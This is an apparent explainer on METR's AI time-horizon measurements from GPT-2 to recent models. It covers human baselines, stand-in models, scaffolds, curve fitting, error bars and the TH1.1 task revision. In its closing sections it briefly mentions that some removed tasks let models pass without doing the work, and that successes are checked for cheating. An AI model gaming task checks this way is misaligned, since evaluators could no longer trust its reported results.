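| Count failed attempts | Horizons rise by 28 to 47% |
| Assume a systematic error as large as the spread between people | Horizons shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction |

The 14% is small beside the existing twofold error bars, but the systematic error is more serious. Its size is close to METR's noise estimate, in which one standard deviation between attempts is a factor of about 2.2. Nobody has shown that METR's times are wrong by this much, but different baseliners could plausibly shift them that far. If METR had hired people who work at half the speed, every task length and every horizon would double.

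A shift like that moves the whole trend up or down without changing its slope, so the doubling time stays the same. The ratio between GPT-2 and GPT-4 would also stay the same if the shift affected tasks that take seconds and tasks that take minutes equally. It might not, because METR timed employees on SWAA and contractors on HCAST. If only the HCAST times were 2.3 times too long, the results would overstate GPT-4's lead over GPT-2 by about the same factor.

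ErnestScribbler identifies one bias that could change even the doubling time. METR tries to match baseliners to suitable tasks, so the strongest people may have worked on the hardest tasks. If so, they would finish faster than a typical baseliner, which would make the hard tasks look too short and progress look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test this.

The split between employees and contractors could produce a similar bias at the short end, but in the opposite direction. If METR's employees answer simple software questions faster than its contractors would, the SWAA times are too short compared with contractors' times, and so is GPT-2's horizon. Timing a few contractors on SWAA with the same web app would show the size of the difference.

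## Running the old and new models on the tasks

METR ran the original GPT-2 and GPT-4, but for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 it used stand-ins that OpenAI released in 2023 as replacements. OpenAI published GPT-2's weights, so anyone can run it. For GPT-4, METR used gpt-4-0314, the March 2023 snapshot. The quality of the stand-ins therefore affects comparisons involving GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and the trend line through all the models, but not a direct comparison of GPT-2 with GPT-4.

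OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes, but Kwa and colleagues list it in their results only as GPT-2, so it is unclear which size they tested. The smaller versions would probably score lower than the full model, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

### The stand-ins for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5

METR chose the stand-ins on the grounds that OpenAI advertises them as equivalent in performance. However, OpenAI's documentation page *davinci-002* calls the model a "replacement" for two of the original GPT-3 models, davinci and the smaller curie, and does not say that it performs as well as davinci. Microsoft's model catalogue entry, also titled *davinci-002*, describes it as "a smaller, faster model".

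Neither company gives the size of davinci-002, but there is firmer evidence about babbage-002, which OpenAI released alongside it in August 2023. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) used ordinary queries to work out the width of several OpenAI models, which is how many numbers a model uses internally to represent each piece of text. The original babbage has a width of 2,048 and babbage-002 has a width of 1,536, and OpenAI confirmed both figures. So babbage-002 is a different network from the model it replaced, and davinci-002 probably is too.

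The training text for davinci-002 runs to September 2021, more than a year after OpenAI announced GPT-3. The model can take in 16,384 tokens (words or pieces of words), eight times as many as the 2020 model. Neither model was trained to follow instructions. Newer training text should make davinci-002 better than the original and a smaller network should make it worse, so it is unclear whether its results overstate or understate GPT-3's.

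The obvious check would be to run both models on the same questions. EleutherAI, a group that develops open language models, used this approach to estimate the sizes of OpenAI's original commercial models by comparing their benchmark scores with those in the GPT-3 paper. METR couldn't do the same for davinci-002 because OpenAI retired the original davinci in January 2024, before METR wrote the SWAA tasks.

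The likely direction of the error is clearer for GPT-3.5, because the stand-in is probably more capable than the original model. METR gives GPT-3.5 the March 2022 date of code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-002. In July 2023, OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* described the stand-in, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, as "trained similarly to text-davinci-003", a model that OpenAI released in November 2022. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models* gives June 2021 as the end of the training data for both text-davinci models, so the later one didn't have newer text to learn from. But OpenAI had eight more months to work on its training methods before releasing it. At one doubling every 207 days, the length of the tasks models can complete grows by a factor of a little over two in eight months.

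METR plots each stand-in at the original model's release date, which is right if the two perform equally. Plotting davinci-002 at its own release date, August 2023, would be worse, because it was far from the best model available by then and its nine seconds would fall about 50 times below the trend. But if davinci-002 is better than the 2020 model, the plot shows OpenAI reaching that level of ability too early. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 then looks too large and the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 too small. If davinci-002 is worse, the errors are reversed.

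The distinction is easily lost when other sites copy the numbers. Epoch AI's *GPT-3 175B (davinci)* lists METR's nine-second result and a release date of 28 May 2020 under the original model, which METR never ran.

### A prompt for short tasks and a scaffold for long ones

On SWAA, a model has no tools and only has to answer the question that follows the solved examples.

HCAST and RE-Bench tasks need a scaffold. For GPT-4 and both stand-ins, Kwa and colleagues used a basic one called modular-public, which works in a loop:

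1. The model can reason in writing, and then writes one command in Python or Bash, the language of the Linux command line.
2. The scaffold runs the command on the task's computer and adds the output to the text that the model sees next.
3. The loop repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches its usage limit.

The scaffold also trims this growing record to fit the model's context window, which is the most text the model can take in at once. METR developed the scaffold on a separate set of tasks and gave the models no hints for particular tasks.

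GPT-2's context window is 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words, which is too short to hold the scaffold's instructions, the task and a record of earlier commands. METR therefore never ran GPT-2 on HCAST or RE-Bench and assumed it would score zero on each of those tasks. These assumed zeros make up 104 of GPT-2's 170 results.

Kwa and colleagues consider the zeros reasonable because davinci-002, a far more capable model, scores zero on the same tasks. They also repeated the analysis without the zeros, and this had a negligible effect on all their results. That is expected, because a failure hardly moves a fitted curve at task lengths where the curve already predicts failure.

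The argument from GPT-3 is sound on whether GPT-2 could work as an agent, but it doesn't show that either model lacked the knowledge for every one-minute task. Some of the shortest HCAST tasks require a simple fact from Wikipedia, and a model might answer a few of these from memory if given the question in a SWAA-style prompt. METR didn't test this, so part of the drop from SWAA to HCAST may come from the change of set-up.

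### Success rates and the missing overlap

The table gives average success rates on each set of tasks.

| Model | What METR ran | SWAA | HCAST | RE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 | 0.40 | Not run, counted as 0 | Not run, counted as 0 |
| GPT-3 | davinci-002 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4 | gpt-4-0314 | 0.98 | 0.23 | 0.00 |

Hardly any task in the suite is informative about both GPT-2 and GPT-4. GPT-4's score on SWAA is so close to perfect that we can tell it is better than GPT-2 but not by how much. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 0.97 on SWAA, slightly below the March version, but 0.30 on HCAST, which is clearly better than the March version. GPT-4 has a useful mixture of successes and failures on HCAST, but GPT-2's scores there are all assumed to be zero.

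The models between GPT-2 and GPT-4 provide little evidence connecting results on SWAA with results on HCAST. GPT-2 and GPT-3 are easy to compare because both get a middling share of SWAA right, but GPT-3.5 passes nearly all of SWAA and fails nearly all of HCAST. If the figures in the table are plain averages over eight runs per task, GPT-3.5 failed about 26 of 528 runs on SWAA and succeeded in about 8 of 776 on HCAST. Those few failures and successes are the only direct link between the two halves of the scale.

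Test designers normally avoid this situation by giving different groups some of the same questions. Suppose two classes each average 60%, but on different tests. The second class may be as good as the first, or it may be weaker and have had easier questions. If ten questions appear on both tests, the results on those ten show which class is stronger, and therefore which test was harder.

The usual statistical method for such problems is item response theory, which uses right and wrong answers to estimate both the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the people answering them. Questions that everyone in a group passes, or that everyone fails, provide almost no information about differences within that group. METR's method borrows the logistic curve from this theory but measures each task's difficulty by how long it takes humans. Kwa and colleagues note that each model's horizon therefore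 doesn't depend on how the other models did, whereas in standard item response theory it can.

Measuring tasks by how long they take humans lets METR compare two models that have almost no informative tasks in common. But the comparison assumes that human time reflects how hard a task is for models. If a four-minute task is harder for models, relative to a four-second one, than its length suggests, GPT-2 and GPT-4 have no shared results that would reveal the error.

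Human time predicts success well over the whole range. Kwa and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between models' success and the logarithm of human time, higher than the average correlation of 0.73 between the results of one model and another. But the range is very wide, so the overall correlation could be strong even with a sizeable shift between SWAA and HCAST.

One METR experiment shows that a change to a task can make it slower for people but easier for a model. In an HCAST task, people and models search a set of folders for a fact in "the AR report". METR made a messier variant with meaningless file names and no mention of the report's name. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact words "AR report", found nothing because the file said "ARA report", and guessed. Without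 a name to search for, it looked more widely. This is a single task, but it is a reason not to read much into where any one task falls on the time scale.

### Correcting for guesses

Suppose GPT-2 knows the answer to a share *k* of four-option questions and gets a quarter of the rest right by guessing. A score of 0.40 then means:

0.40 = *k* + 0.25 × (1 − *k*), so *k* = (0.40 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 = 0.20

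So GPT-2 would answer only one question in five correctly without guessing. The same correction lowers GPT-3's score from 0.65 to 0.53 and GPT-4's from 0.98 to 0.97. It raises the ratio of GPT-3's score to GPT-2's from 1.6 to 2.7. The formula doesn't require random guesses, because a model that always picks option 2 also gets a quarter of the questions right if the correct answers are spread evenly over the four positions.

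The correction shouldn't apply to the fill-in items. If SWAA has 51 multiple-choice and 15 fill-in items, as is likely, GPT-2's corrected score on all of SWAA is between 21% and 28%, depending on how many of its correct answers were on fill-in items.

Guessing also makes a 50% success rate easier to reach. On four-option questions, a model can average 50% by working out a third of the answers and guessing the rest, whereas on HCAST tasks it has to do the work half the time. GPT-2's horizon is therefore based on an easier standard than GPT-4's. Correcting for guessing would shorten GPT-2's horizon and make the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4 larger.

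One version of item response theory includes a term for the chance of a lucky guess. Kwa and colleagues set this term to zero. They reply that this affects only GPT-2 and GPT-3, which is a reasonable defense for a trend over six years, but less so for a comparison that starts from GPT-2.

### How GPT-3 and GPT-4 failed

In individual runs, the two models failed at different stages. GPT-3's stand-in often failed before it had carried out any action. The scaffold requires the name of a tool in angle brackets before and after each command. In one run that Kwa and colleagues describe, davinci-002 responded to a reminder of this format with five lines that each began with a tool's name and a single ">" sign, as if copying the screen of a command-line session. Some of the lines were sensible, such as one to create a file called test.txt, but the scaffold couldn't recognise any of them as a command.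 The last line would have submitted "python main.py" as the answer.

This is natural behaviour for a model that only continues text. A less strict scaffold could have accepted those lines, though davinci-002 would still have had to choose useful commands and react to the results.

GPT-4 generally got its commands to run but failed to recover when something went wrong. In 12 of the 31 failed runs that METR sorted, it kept repeating the failed action, such as rerunning a command that had produced an error. Those runs used the November 2023 version of GPT-4, and there is no such count for the March version, which is the one compared with GPT-2.

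The original mistake could be very small. GPT-4 Turbo of April 2024, a slightly later model, put a backslash in the wrong place while fixing a short Python program. It tried many times to fix the resulting error without identifying what was wrong, then gave up. On the same kind of task, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet put code in the wrong place and created duplicate functions while trying to fix it, but eventually solved the problem by rewriting the whole file.

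Kwa and colleagues also sorted 32 failed runs from o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024. Only 2 involved repeated failures, while 16 ended because the model gave up or submitted its answer too early. The fall from 12 to 2 is large enough to suggest that o1 really is better at recovering from mistakes. But the two samples aren't fully comparable, because o1 succeeds at more tasks, so its failures are on harder ones.

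The samples contain similar numbers of reasoning errors, 6 for GPT-4 and 7 for o1. Much of the difference in horizon between models of this period therefore came from how well they handled tools and errors. The counts don't show how much of this came from extra training after a model has learned to predict text.

### What a different scaffold does to the result

A horizon belongs to a model and its scaffold together. METR got a measure of the scaffold's influence when it moved from Vivaria, its own software for running tests, to Inspect, a widely used system from the UK AI Security Institute. The move also changed the scaffold and its prompts. METR ran several models under both systems, and three of them on both task suites:

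| Model | TH1, Vivaria | TH1, Inspect | TH1.1, Vivaria | TH1.1, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min | 6 min | 5 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 59 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| o3 | 94 min | 78 min | 116 min | 119 min |

GPT-4o, OpenAI's May 2024 successor to GPT-4, had a time horizon about a third shorter under Inspect than under Vivaria on the same tasks. The confidence intervals overlap widely, at 4.2 to 18.1 minutes under Vivaria and 2.8 to 12.4 under Inspect. But they include uncertainty from the choice of tasks, which can't explain the difference here because the tasks didn't change. When METR compared the scores task by task, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria. METR concludes that both models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, but it doesn't know why they did better with Vivaria's.

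Claude Sonnet 4.5's result rose from 122 to 164 minutes with the move to Inspect, while Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 289 to 270. No single correction would therefore convert results from one system to the other. The small differences on TH1.1 suggest that the effect of the move also depends on the tasks.

The estimate for GPT-4 fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes in the revision because of the changed tasks and chance differences between runs. The scaffold didn't contribute, because METR ran GPT-4 on the new tasks under Vivaria while the model was still available. If Inspect had lowered GPT-4's estimate as much as it lowered GPT-4o's on the new suite, the estimate would have been just under three minutes.

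METR left GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 out of the move partly because these models would have needed large changes to the scaffold. Their SWAA results depend on the wording of a prompt rather than on a scaffold, and there is no comparable test of how much a different prompt would have changed those results.

GPT-4 might also have done better with more work on its set-up. Kwa and colleagues write that the right set-up can make a very large difference to a model's performance, and they regard their results as a reasonable lower bound. They spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time on each of o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and made at most minor changes for the other models. For o1 they used a more elaborate scaffold called Triframe. At each step, the model proposes six commands and scores each one twice, and the scaffold runs the command with the best average. Letting GPT-4 run for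 longer would probably not have helped, because most of the models stopped improving well before they reached their limits.

METR now first tries each new model on a small set of development tasks, where it picks among several scaffolds and fixes spurious failures. It then runs the model six times on each task and has people check suspicious successes for cheating. GPT-4's horizon comes from an older, simpler procedure, so recent models may look slightly better by comparison.

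Outsiders can no longer settle the matter by trying a better scaffold on the original GPT-4 (gpt-4-0314). OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists that model's shutdown date as 26 March 2026 and the shutdown date for both stand-ins as 28 September 2026.

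## Fitting the success curve and reading off the horizon

The curve that METR fits to a model's successes and failures has this formula:

*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

- *p* is the predicted chance that the model succeeds at a task.
- *t* is the task's human time.
- *h* is the model's 50% time horizon.
- β is the slope, which sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*x*)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

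METR already has *t* from its baselines, so it only has to fit *h* and β. When a task's length equals *h*, the two logarithms cancel and the predicted success rate is σ(0), or one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon.

The formula is easier to work with as odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

*p* ÷ (1 − *p*) = (*h* ÷ *t*)^β

If the slope is 1, a task twice as long as the horizon has odds of success of 1 to 2, a 33% chance, and one ten times as long has odds of 1 to 10, a 9% chance. With a smaller slope, the chance falls more slowly. Only the ratio of task length to horizon matters, so going from 4 seconds to 8 has the same effect on the odds as going from 4 hours to 8.

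### From runs to two numbers

METR first reduces every run to a success or a failure, discarding partial credit. When Kwa and colleagues kept the partial scores instead, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon rose from 56 minutes to nearly two hours. They think this overstates what recent models can do, because on most tasks it is easier to average half marks than to match human performance half the time. GPT-2's horizon would stay the same, since SWAA answers are either right or wrong.

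Next, METR gives each task a weight of one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A task that is alone in its family has a weight of 1, and each task in a family of four has a weight of one half, so the whole family counts as two tasks. The 66 SWAA items belong to only five families, so they count as at most about 18 tasks.

A computer then searches for the *h* and β that make the model's actual results most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. For each task, it takes the model's observed success rate *S* and the curve's prediction *p*, and adds up this quantity over all the tasks:

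weight × (*S* log *p* + (1 − *S*) log(1 − *p*))

The best curve is the one with the highest total. METR does this separately for each model.

Because of the logarithms, surprising results have a large effect on the fit. If the curve gives a model a 96% chance of success on a task, a failure lowers the total by 3.2 before weighting, compared with 0.12 if the curve gives it an 11% chance. A few failures on very easy tasks can therefore flatten the curve.

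Doing better on short tasks can shorten a model's estimated horizon. In its note on modelling assumptions, METR took the results of Claude Opus 4.6, then the model with the longest horizon, and changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. The estimate fell from 12 hours to 9 because the curve no longer had to be so flat to fit those failures. No other model's horizon fell much in this test, probably because Opus 4.6's horizon was the closest to the length of the longest tasks in the suite, leaving few longer tasks to constrain the curve.

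The method also treats repeated runs on one task as independent, which they aren't. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's runs on a task all succeed or all fail in 83% of cases, while independent runs would do so in about 60%. Eight runs on one task therefore contain much less information than eight separate tasks would. Error bars based on the number of runs would be far too narrow, though the curve itself isn't necessarily wrong.

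### Working out GPT-4's curve

The same curve gives a horizon for any success rate. Turning the odds formula upside down gives (*t* ÷ *h*)^β = 1/*p* − 1, and solving for *t* gives:

*t* = *h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

For an 80% success rate, 1/*p* − 1 is 0.25, so a slope of 1 makes the 80% horizon a quarter of the 50% horizon. In METR's paper, the 50% horizon is four to six times as long as the 80% horizon, which corresponds to slopes between 1 and about 0.77. These slopes assume natural logarithms.

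Take GPT-4's horizon on TH1, 5.4 minutes, and an illustrative slope of 0.86, which makes the 80% horizon five times shorter, or 65 seconds. For a 15-minute task:

- Odds of success: (5.4 ÷ 15)^0.86 ≈ 0.415
- Chance of success: 0.415 ÷ 1.415 ≈ 29%

The same steps give 96% for an 8-second task, 11% for a one-hour task and 2% for an eight-hour one.

These predictions agree reasonably well with GPT-4's average scores. GPT-4 scored 98% on SWAA, where most items take 2 to 15 seconds, and the curve predicts 98% at 4 seconds and 93% at 15. It scored 23% on HCAST, which matches the curve's prediction for a 22-minute task, a plausible typical length for tasks that range from one minute to many hours. GPT-4 never succeeded on the eight-hour RE-Bench tasks, but this isn't surprising, because a 2% chance on each of about 56 runs gives an expected total of about one success.

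This kind of agreement is a weak test of the fit, because almost any falling curve is near 100% at a few seconds and near zero at eight hours, and the HCAST average mixes very different task lengths. Nguyen and Fithian applied a stricter test by grouping the runs by task length. They found that the logistic curve fits worst for models of the GPT-4 era, because it can't match the flat stretch in success rates between 2 and 30 minutes.

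For GPT-2, with a horizon of 2.4 seconds and the same slope, the curve predicts a 17% success rate on 15-second questions, which is below the 25% that random guessing gets on questions with four options. METR's curve falls towards zero as tasks get longer and cannot level off at the guessing rate.

### How much to trust the 80% horizon

METR reads the 80% horizon off the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon. In a note for METR, one of the paper's main authors explains that the curve has only two fitted numbers, so it can't match high and low success rates independently. A model that gets better at tasks it usually fails can therefore end up with a shorter 80% horizon.

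Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons doubled every 204 days, almost the same as the 207 days for 50% horizons. The agreement is reassuring, but less so than if the two had been measured separately, because the doubling times would be identical whatever the data if every model's fitted curve had the same slope.

The early GPT models also have little data near the 80% point. GPT-4's 80% horizon of 65 seconds falls in the gap between the SWAA and HCAST tasks. If GPT-2's curve had the same slope as GPT-4's, its 80% horizon would be about half a second, shorter than any task in the suite.

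Estimating horizons at higher success rates means extrapolating further from the data. The illustrative curve gives GPT-4 a 99% horizon of 1.5 seconds, shorter than GPT-2's 50% horizon. The author's note for METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

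The same author would prefer a more flexible curve that never rises. METR kept the simple one partly because it is easy to understand and partly because there are too few tasks to fit many more parameters. It is also quick to compute, which matters because reproducing the results takes around 300,000 fits.

### Difficulty from people or from models

The usual two-parameter version of item response theory, which METR adapted, is:

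*p* = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty))

METR replaces difficulty with the logarithm of the time humans take to complete a task, so ability becomes the logarithm of the horizon. An ability score such as 1.3 normally has no unit and can be interpreted only by comparison with other scores on the same test, but a horizon of five minutes can be understood on its own.

METR also fits a slope for each model instead of each task. The usual version would require estimating a difficulty and a slope for each of the 170 tasks, or 340 numbers, from only 16 models. METR's version needs two numbers per model, or 32, but it can't account for tasks that separate strong models from weak ones unusually well, or for tasks that are much harder for models than for people.

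Nguyen and Fithian tested how much this matters by fitting a version in which each task's difficulty starts from the time humans take but can move up or down to fit the models' results. The resulting ability scores, once stretched and shifted to fit METR's scale, matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is perfect). So METR's method ranks and spaces the models much as a method that adjusts difficulty to their results would. But the match doesn't show that the horizons are correct as lengths of time, and Nguyen and Fithian suggest that METR's curve may in effect measure ability rather than a time horizon.

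The match also tells us little about the distance from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which have almost no informative tasks in common.

### Error bars

METR estimates the uncertainty in a horizon with a bootstrap, which imitates repeating the study by drawing new samples from the existing data. It works at three levels:

1. Draw task families at random, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
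2. Within each chosen family, draw tasks in the same way.
3. Within each chosen task, draw runs in the same way.

METR then recomputes the weights and fits the curve again. It repeats this procedure 10,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the resulting horizons as the confidence interval. For GPT-4 on TH1, the interval is 2.5 to 10.3 minutes.

METR draws whole task families because the tasks within each family are very similar. GPT-2's horizon depends on only five families, and each has roughly a one-in-three chance of being absent from any draw.

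The interval describes how much the horizon might change if METR wrote a new set of similar tasks. It doesn't account for errors in the human times, the effect of a different scaffold or the choice of curve. Adding tasks should narrow the interval, and for the newest models it did. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its horizon on TH1 to 2.3 times on TH1.1. GPT-4's interval on TH1.1, from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes, is no narrower relative to its horizon than it was on TH1. METR more than doubled the number of tasks that take eight hours or longer, but those tasks add almost no information about GPT-4's horizon.

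### Do the models share their errors?

Kwa and colleagues argue that the trend is more certain than any one model's horizon because errors are highly correlated between models. If METR chose tasks that are easy for their length, every model's measured horizon would be longer, but the comparison between models would barely change.

The paper's data partly support this. For each task, the paper compares a model's actual success rate with the rate predicted from the task's length. The differences have an average correlation of 0.38 between models, so some tasks are harder for models in general than their length suggests. But much of the difference is specific to the model, since the correlation is far below 1.

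The argument also requires the models' horizons to depend on the same tasks, but GPT-2's and GPT-4's depend on different ones. An unusually easy set of HCAST tasks would lengthen GPT-4's horizon without changing GPT-2's, so their errors should be close to independent. If each horizon is uncertain by a factor of two and the errors are independent, the ratio between the horizons is uncertain by a factor of about 2.7. If the errors were fully shared, the ratio would have almost no uncertainty.

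METR's move from the TH1 task suite to TH1.1 shows something similar over a smaller range. It shortened the horizons of the two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57%, but lengthened o3's by 29% and GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different range of difficulty, so chance doesn't explain all of the change. The models with horizons of minutes moved in the opposite direction to those with horizons of hours. The horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-4 depend on tasks that are even further apart.

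The author's note for METR describes the error bars on comparisons between models only as "a bit smaller", which is a more cautious claim than the paper's. METR also runs the bootstrap separately for each model, so its published intervals can't show how much error any two models share.

The horizon doubled about 11 times from GPT-2 to o3, so a twofold error in either model's horizon would change that count by only one. The estimate of the long-run growth rate can therefore be fairly accurate even if errors in the individual horizons don't cancel out.

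### The correction of March 2026

Until 3 March 2026, METR's program scored each curve by how probable it was, minus a penalty equal to the square of the slope. Penalties of this kind, called regularisation, are a standard way to stop a fit from following noise too closely, but METR had no good reason to push slopes towards zero and describes the penalty as a mistake. The program now uses a penalty 10,000 times weaker, which has no practical effect.

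The penalty made every curve slightly too flat. This moved the horizon in a direction that depended on the model:

- **Weak models** fail most tasks. Flattening the curve raises the predicted success on long tasks, so the fit compensates by moving the whole curve towards shorter tasks. The horizon comes out too short.
- **Strong models** pass most tasks. Flattening the curve lowers the predicted success on short tasks, so the fit moves the curve towards longer tasks. The horizon comes out too long.

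The correction shortened the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. The 80% horizons had generally been too short, and the correction changed them more for earlier models.

METR published its horizon estimates for GPT-2 (2 seconds) and GPT-4 (5.4 and 3.5 minutes) before the correction. The estimates for both models are probably slightly too low, because GPT-2 fails nearly every task and GPT-4 has the shortest horizon of the models that METR measured on TH1.1. Since the errors are in the same direction, they partly cancel when the two models are compared. Kwa and colleagues had also varied the strength of the penalty when they checked their trend, and it made little difference.

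### Other curves

After the correction, METR tried about ten other ways to fit the success rates. The main alternatives relax different assumptions:

- **Common slope.** All models share one value of β, and each has only its own horizon.
- **Reliability ceiling.** The predicted chance of success never exceeds 99.5%, which allows for an occasional failure on even the easiest task. Research on people suggests that they fail trivial tasks about once in 100 to 200 attempts.
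- **Weibull curve.** This comes from survival analysis, which studies how long things last before they fail. The chance of a fatal error can rise or fall as a task goes on.
- **Cauchy curve.** This S-shaped curve approaches 0% and 100% much more slowly than the logistic, so surprising results affect it less.
- **Curves without a set shape.** These follow the observed success rates locally, for example by averaging over all tasks within a factor of two in length.

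To compare the curves, METR hid one task family at a time from a model's data, fitted each curve to the rest and predicted the model's results on the hidden family. It hid whole families because results on related tasks would have made a single hidden task too easy to predict. The common slope predicted best on both of METR's measures of error. The original curve, the reliability ceiling and the Weibull curve were less accurate, and about equally so.

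Nguyen and Fithian confirmed the result with a similar test, in which the common slope beat separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures. With so few tasks, a slope fitted to each model separately seems to reflect noise more than a real difference between models.

A common slope also makes models easier to compare, because the ratio between two models' horizons is then the same at every success rate. With separate slopes, GPT-4's lead over GPT-2 could be larger or smaller at 80% than at 50%, and there is too little data to know which.

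For recent models, reasonable alternative curves lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The choice of curve matters most for Opus 4.6 and less for most other models. With reasonable curves, the results generally stay within the existing confidence intervals.

A common slope changes GPT-4's horizon little. Nguyen and Fithian use it as their starting point and give GPT-4's horizon on TH1.1 as 4 minutes, compared with METR's 3.5. A curve that can level off between 2 and 30 minutes has a larger effect, moving some horizons in this range outside METR's 95% intervals. All the S-shaped curves that METR tried fall steadily through those lengths, so they could agree closely and still share an error.

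### A half-life for AI agents

The simplest alternative has only one fitted number. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, derives it from his assumption of a constant failure rate per minute of human time. An agent's chance of success then shrinks like the amount of a radioactive substance:

*p* = 0.5^(*t* ÷ *h*)

The horizon is now a half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so a model that completes 70% of half-hour tasks should complete 49% of one-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% one:

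ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5 ≈ 0.322

Ord predicted that a model's 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, while METR's curves give a sixth to a quarter. He compared his prediction with an early estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, and considered the difference within the margin of error.

The half-life model explains why an agent that can do a day's work may still fail at a two-day task. If it has a 50% chance of getting through each day's work, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both. A constant failure rate would arise if long tasks were chains of steps and failing any one step ruined the whole task. That fits the many runs in which GPT-4 kept repeating a failed action.

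Ord drew his curves over METR's charts and judged that they fitted about as well overall as METR's, better for some models and worse for others. He argued that his simpler curve should be the default until a formal test ruled it out.

Within a year, another analyst formally tested the constant failure rate by fitting Weibull curves to METR's data. Ord then withdrew the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). The Weibull curve has a shape number, *k*, which is 1 if the failure rate is constant and below 1 if it falls as the task goes on. The fitted *k* was below 1 for every model, usually around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people.

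The failure rate can fall without agents becoming more reliable as they work. Ord had pointed out in the original paper that some tasks may be easier per minute than others. Models fail the hard ones early, so the long tasks they do complete are mostly easy for their length. The average failure rate then falls even if the rate for each task is constant.

The table shows what three curves predict for GPT-4 if all of them have a horizon of 5.4 minutes.

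| Task length | Logistic (β = 0.86) | Constant failure rate | Weibull (*k* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 96% | 98% | 93% |
| 1 minute | 81% | 88% | 78% |
| 5.4 minutes | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 15 minutes | 29% | 15% | 28% |
| 1 hour | 11% | 0.05% | 5% |

The logistic and Weibull curves are close over most of this range, and Ord reports that the logistic fits METR's data slightly better. They differ much more at the extremes. He reports that 99% horizons are 20 times shorter with the Weibull curve than with the logistic, and that we can't tell from the data which is right.

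The choice of curve also matters when checking GPT-4's horizon from its SWAA score alone. That check gave 2.9 minutes, close to METR's values, by assuming a constant failure rate. The same score implies about 8 minutes under the logistic curve with a slope of 0.86, and 30 minutes under a Weibull curve with *k* = 0.6. The agreement therefore depended on an assumption that Ord has since dropped, and we can learn very little about GPT-4's horizon from its near-perfect score on short questions.

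## Repeating the measurement with other tasks

METR itself made the closest repeat of its measurement when it replaced TH1 with TH1.1 in January 2026. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. Of the changed tasks, 27 got a new definition, 13 a new human time and 13 both. Most of the tasks it changed or removed had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes that let a model pass without doing the work. The added tasks are HCAST tasks that passed METR's quality checks only after the paper.

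The table gives horizons in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
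| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

GPT-5's horizon was 26 times as long as the March 2023 GPT-4's on TH1 and 61 times as long on TH1.1, although neither model had changed. The November version of GPT-4 had a horizon 1.6 times as long as the March version's on TH1, but only slightly longer on TH1.1.

Most of the new estimates are inside the old intervals. The November GPT-4 is an exception, with a new estimate of 3.6 minutes against an old lower limit of 4.0. The old intervals allow for an entirely new set of tasks, but TH1.1 shares 155 of its 228 tasks with TH1, 102 of them unchanged, so the estimates should have moved much less than the intervals allow.

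Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for models, so a small change in GPT-4's scores can move its horizon a lot. If a model passes 52% of three-minute tasks and 48% of ten-minute ones, its horizon is between three and ten minutes, and a change of two percentage points in its scores could move the horizon to either end. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

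METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured on TH1, so its current long-run trend combines the TH1 values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with new values for GPT-4 and later models. The doubling time is 196 days, the same as on TH1 with models up to late 2025, though the points fit a straight line slightly less well.

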